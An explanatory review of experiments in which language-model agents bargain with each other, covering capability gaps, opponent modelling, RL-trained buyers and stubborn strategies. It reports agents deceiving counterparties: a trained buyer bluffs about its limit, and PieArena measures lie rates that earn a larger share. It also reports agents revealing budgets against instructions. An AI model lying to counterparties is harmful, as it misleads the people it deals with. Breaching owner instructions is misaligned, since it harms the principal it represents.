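Experiments in which language models bargain with each other show what happens when unequal agents meet without commitment devices or access to each other's code. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $60. A deal creates a surplus of $20, and the price determines how they share it. This is a mixed-motive game because they want different prices, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. A stronger agent could help its owner by closing more deals, finding better ones, or taking a larger share of the surplus.

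### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Each received a $100 budget and an agent, which posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without consulting its owner again.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. After a survey, the participants exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

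| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No (p = 0.057) |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | No (p = 0.378) |

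The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% or 13% of the price to either side. In one case, the same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The price estimates cover only completed deals, and the agents chose their own partners. If Opus was better at finding promising partners, the estimates overstate its skill at haggling. Opus's extra deals also don't show that stronger agents create more trade, since Opus may have taken buyers Haiku would otherwise have reached.

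People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. But these people had seen their results from all four markets side by side, whereas the bicycle's owner in an ordinary market would see only the $38.

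Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold. It also had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave such instructions. The agents could follow instructions about style. For example, one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

### More to share, and a smaller share for the weaker side

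In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided together which public projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

More capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The weaker side can therefore end up with less even when the total grows. For example, if a better opponent raises the total from 100 to 110 but takes 60% of it instead of half, the weaker side's gain falls from 50 to 44. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that play changes from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. However, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability didn't consistently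 improve results when competition was strong.

Judging exploitation requires a standard of fairness. A thesis version from April 2026, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, used the Nash bargaining solution for items and treaties. For public projects, it used a rule that ties each agent's contribution to how much it values the project. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, whereas the conference version describes treaty bargaining as the game most robust to unequal ability. In the project game, agents with scarce funds mainly struggled to coordinate. Early tests with more than two agents suggested that stronger models could keep or extend their advantage by forming coalitions.

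Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured the disadvantage in money. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer made the first offer, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They then compared matches between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of their stronger models, with matches in which a weaker model replaced one copy.

| Weaker model | Pays as buyer, compared with an even match | Receives as seller, compared with an even match |
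|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

Weak buyers had less to lose than weak sellers, because two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled only about 6% below the retail price on average. A buyer who got no discount would therefore have paid about 6% more. For sellers, the percentages understate the damage because they measure changes in price, not profit. If an item costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the results depend far more on the properties than on the electronics.

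A seller's profit depends on how many deals it closes as well as the prices it gets. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest haggler among the nine models, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of deals better and made the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found similar dominance among six models available in late 2025. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, with a surplus of 20 to divide. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer. In an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when it proposed the division to GPT-4.1 mini, far more than an even split. It also did best in a resource-exchange game when it moved first.

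If an offer in an ultimatum game is final, accepting a small share is the best response, because refusing it earns nothing. An uneven split therefore isn't clear evidence that the responder reasoned poorly. GPT-4.1 mini may have failed to see that it could bargain for more, or it may have been willing to settle.

Other results make capability look less decisive. In a game where delay reduces payoffs and information is private, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that capability determines how much the agents gain in total, while a model's developer strongly influences how they divide it. The developer's effect could outweigh a difference in capability. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark, and they lost 21% to 34% of the best possible surplus to the delay. *Project Deal* avoids the developer effect by comparing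 two models from the same developer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which tested models in scenarios with unequal bargaining power, found no improvement in negotiating ability from better models.

### Does knowing the other side help?

If stronger agents win because they model their opponents better, giving an agent accurate information about its opponent should help it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with two copies of the same model, so that only their information differed. The copies bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. An agent scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal contract.

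| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and gave the seller no advantage. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its margin of error, while the seller's loss of 0.044 is small enough to be chance.

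The sellers correctly identified the buyer's priorities in their written reasoning, but they used this knowledge to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and the seller didn't get a higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer didn't make the deals more efficient.

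When models had to infer how deeply an opponent reasoned, many could calculate a best response but misjudged the opponent. Here, the models judged the opponent correctly but did not choose the best response. A stronger reasoner must do both to benefit from its foresight.

Whether more information helps an agent also depends on the rules of the negotiation. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), GPT-5.1 bargained as a seller in two-message exchanges. When it spoke first, moving from coarse to full information raised its share of the surplus from 68.8% to 97.3%. When it spoke second, the same change cut its share from 27.4% to 0.4%. With so few messages, an opening offer is close to a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and full information lets the first speaker ask for almost everything the other side could accept. This advantage came from the order of moves, since the same model gained or lost depending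 on when it spoke. Several other models divided the surplus more evenly in longer conversations.

### Simulating the opponent before speaking

An agent that doesn't use its knowledge unprompted may do better if a procedure makes it. The method in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* works in three steps before each message:

1. A language model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and takes on the opponent's role.
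2. The agent devises five different strategies and writes a message for each.
3. The agent and the imitation opponent play out the rest of the negotiation after each message, and the agent sends the one that led to the highest simulated reward.

The imitation opponent can be a smaller model than the players. In matches between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was Flash-Lite.

The researchers also tested simpler methods. The table shows how much each changed an agent's reward in repeated price negotiations, compared with the same model answering directly. The margins of error are roughly one to three points.

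| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer / seller | Qwen3, buyer / seller | Llama 3.3, buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think longer | +2.0 / −1.5 | −0.4 / +11.2 | Not available |
| Write five messages and let a model score them | +0.7 / +2.1 | +4.1 / +18.1 | −1.8 / +10.6 |
| Simulate the opponent, without planning different strategies | −1.2 / +2.8 | +1.6 / +11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Simulate the opponent, with different strategies | +3.0 / +2.8 | +10.0 / +18.5 | +4.8 / +14.7 |

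The full method did best or tied for best in every column, but opponent modelling accounts for only part of its success. As a seller, Qwen3 gained almost as much when a model scored its messages without simulating the opponent. Simulation made a clearer difference for buyers. It helped much less when the agent hadn't first come up with distinct strategies, because predicting the opponent accurately is of little use when all the options are alike.

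Thinking longer did not reliably help, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found. Experience by itself made little difference, and results mostly stayed the same when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with a record of their earlier games. In the resource exchange game, the total gain was highest when both sides simulated each other, so both can benefit when each predicts the other better.

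### Training a smaller model to bargain

Practice at bargaining can matter more than general ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from another copy of the model. The buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it captured, with 0 for no deal and a penalty for exceeding its budget. The researchers then compared the trained buyer with much larger models on products it hadn't seen in training.

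| Buyer | Ordinary seller | GPT-5.4 as seller | Seller told to be unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when it faced a GPT-5.4 seller instead of the seller it had practised on. The GPT-5.4 buyer's reward also fell by almost half, so the new seller was probably just harder to beat, rather than the trained buyer having learned only the weaknesses of its practice partner. The trained buyer got better prices but made fewer deals, reaching agreement with the GPT-5.4 seller in 75% of cases, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

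During training, the model first learned to open with very low offers, which soon became so low that sellers walked away. It then raised its offers, and later lowered them again while keeping the seller in the conversation for longer. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. The untrained model opened with $50 and jumped to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. The trained model opened with $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and got the seller to accept by bluffing that it could go no higher.

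The model learned to start low, concede slowly, protect its budget and accept some failed negotiations. These habits don't require deep reasoning about what the other side believes. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that a reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's reward from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered the reward of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, from 0.29 to 0.23.

### Arithmetic, instructions and giving in

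A weaker agent can lose for reasons unrelated to its model of the opponent. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured several of these reasons separately in business-school negotiation cases. GPT-5.2 got 100% of its calculations right, GPT-5 99.6%, Grok 3 15.3% and GPT-4.1 5.4%. Some of the inaccurate models, including Grok 3, still negotiated moderately well, so poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain who loses.

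The researchers also gave agents a procedure for tracking the other side's aims and planning each round. It helped weaker models most and narrowed the gaps between models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 showed no detectable gain in a test of how much surplus two copies of a model could create together. This fits the idea that weaker models lose partly because they don't track their opponent's aims. But the procedure combined tracking with planning, so it's unclear which of the two helped. It also made some models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 57%, perhaps because the procedure gave it more text to handle.

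Models that lied more than their opponents took a larger share, but going from never lying to always lying would add only an estimated three percentage points or so. Deception was often more common when price was the only issue. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% in price-only negotiations and 23% in those with several issues.

Failure to follow instructions can be more expensive. In the consumer market experiments of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded its budget as a buyer 11.8% of the time and sold below cost 7.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers told the seller their budget despite instructions not to. The seller then needed no theory of mind to exploit the budget, and raised the price to match it, sometimes above the retail price.

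Willingness to concede is a separate factor. Buyers with generous budgets often accepted the first price they could afford, even though they were told to get the lowest. Across all the models, average discounts were almost nine percentage points larger at the budget that produced the hardest bargaining than at the one that produced the softest. The accommodating car sellers had a similar weakness, since they knew what the buyer wanted and conceded it.

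Size alone is also a poor guide to success in simpler games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five games, none of them a negotiation. The correlation between size and payoff was only 0.37. Granite 4.1 3B, tied for the smallest model, did best in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It always bid what the item was worth to it, which is the best strategy in this auction whatever the others do, so modelling its opponents would not have helped.

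### Has anyone tested an advantage for the weaker side?

In theory, a weaker reasoner can gain by committing to a demand that a stronger one will foresee and accept. None of these experiments tests this directly. The agents could announce a final offer, but they couldn't bind themselves to it in a way the other side could verify, and they couldn't read each other's code. Qwen 2.5 7B's losses show that instructing a seller not to go below cost doesn't bind it either. Liu, Chen and colleagues enforced the seller's minimum price, but the buyer didn't know that price.

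The closest evidence comes from stubborn opponents. Against the seller told to be unyielding, GPT-5.4's reward fell from 0.40 to about zero. When they did reach a deal, the seller got all but 1.6% of the surplus. This took only a change in the seller's instructions, with no greater ability to predict the buyer. Whether stubbornness helped the seller overall depends on how many deals it prevented, because a seller who gets all of the surplus in one negotiation out of three does worse than one who always gets half.

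In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared nine language-model agents with other strategies, including a rigid one called Tough. They report that Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable. This suggests that a simple strategy can benefit from a more sophisticated opponent's willingness to adapt. But people wrote Tough, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model would work out for itself that it can gain by refusing to move.

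Stubbornness can also backfire when opponents can't see it. In the Chicken games of Mammadli and colleagues, Granite 4.1 8B dared (refused to swerve) 96% of the time, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. The 8B version scored 70 out of 100 and the other two about 87. Each match was a single round in which the players moved without knowing whom they faced, so the 8B version risked a crash by daring, but its opponents couldn't learn to expect this and swerve.

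The stakes were also low. Project Deal's volunteers were colleagues trading second-hand goods, and most other agents bargained for imaginary money or points. A company with millions at stake would have more reason to train its agent specifically for the negotiation, search for flaws in the other side's agent, or find a way to make its demands binding. Developers have also since replaced many of the models tested, and newer models may bargain differently even if unequal ability still matters.

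A direct test would give the weaker agent an enforced minimum price well above its cost and let the stronger agent verify it. Suppose the weaker agent is a seller with a cost of $40 and an enforced minimum of $55, and the stronger agent is a buyer who would pay up to $60. A buyer that responds optimally should pay $55, leaving the seller with three-quarters of the surplus. Researchers would then need to raise the minimum step by step and record both the prices and the number of failed negotiations.
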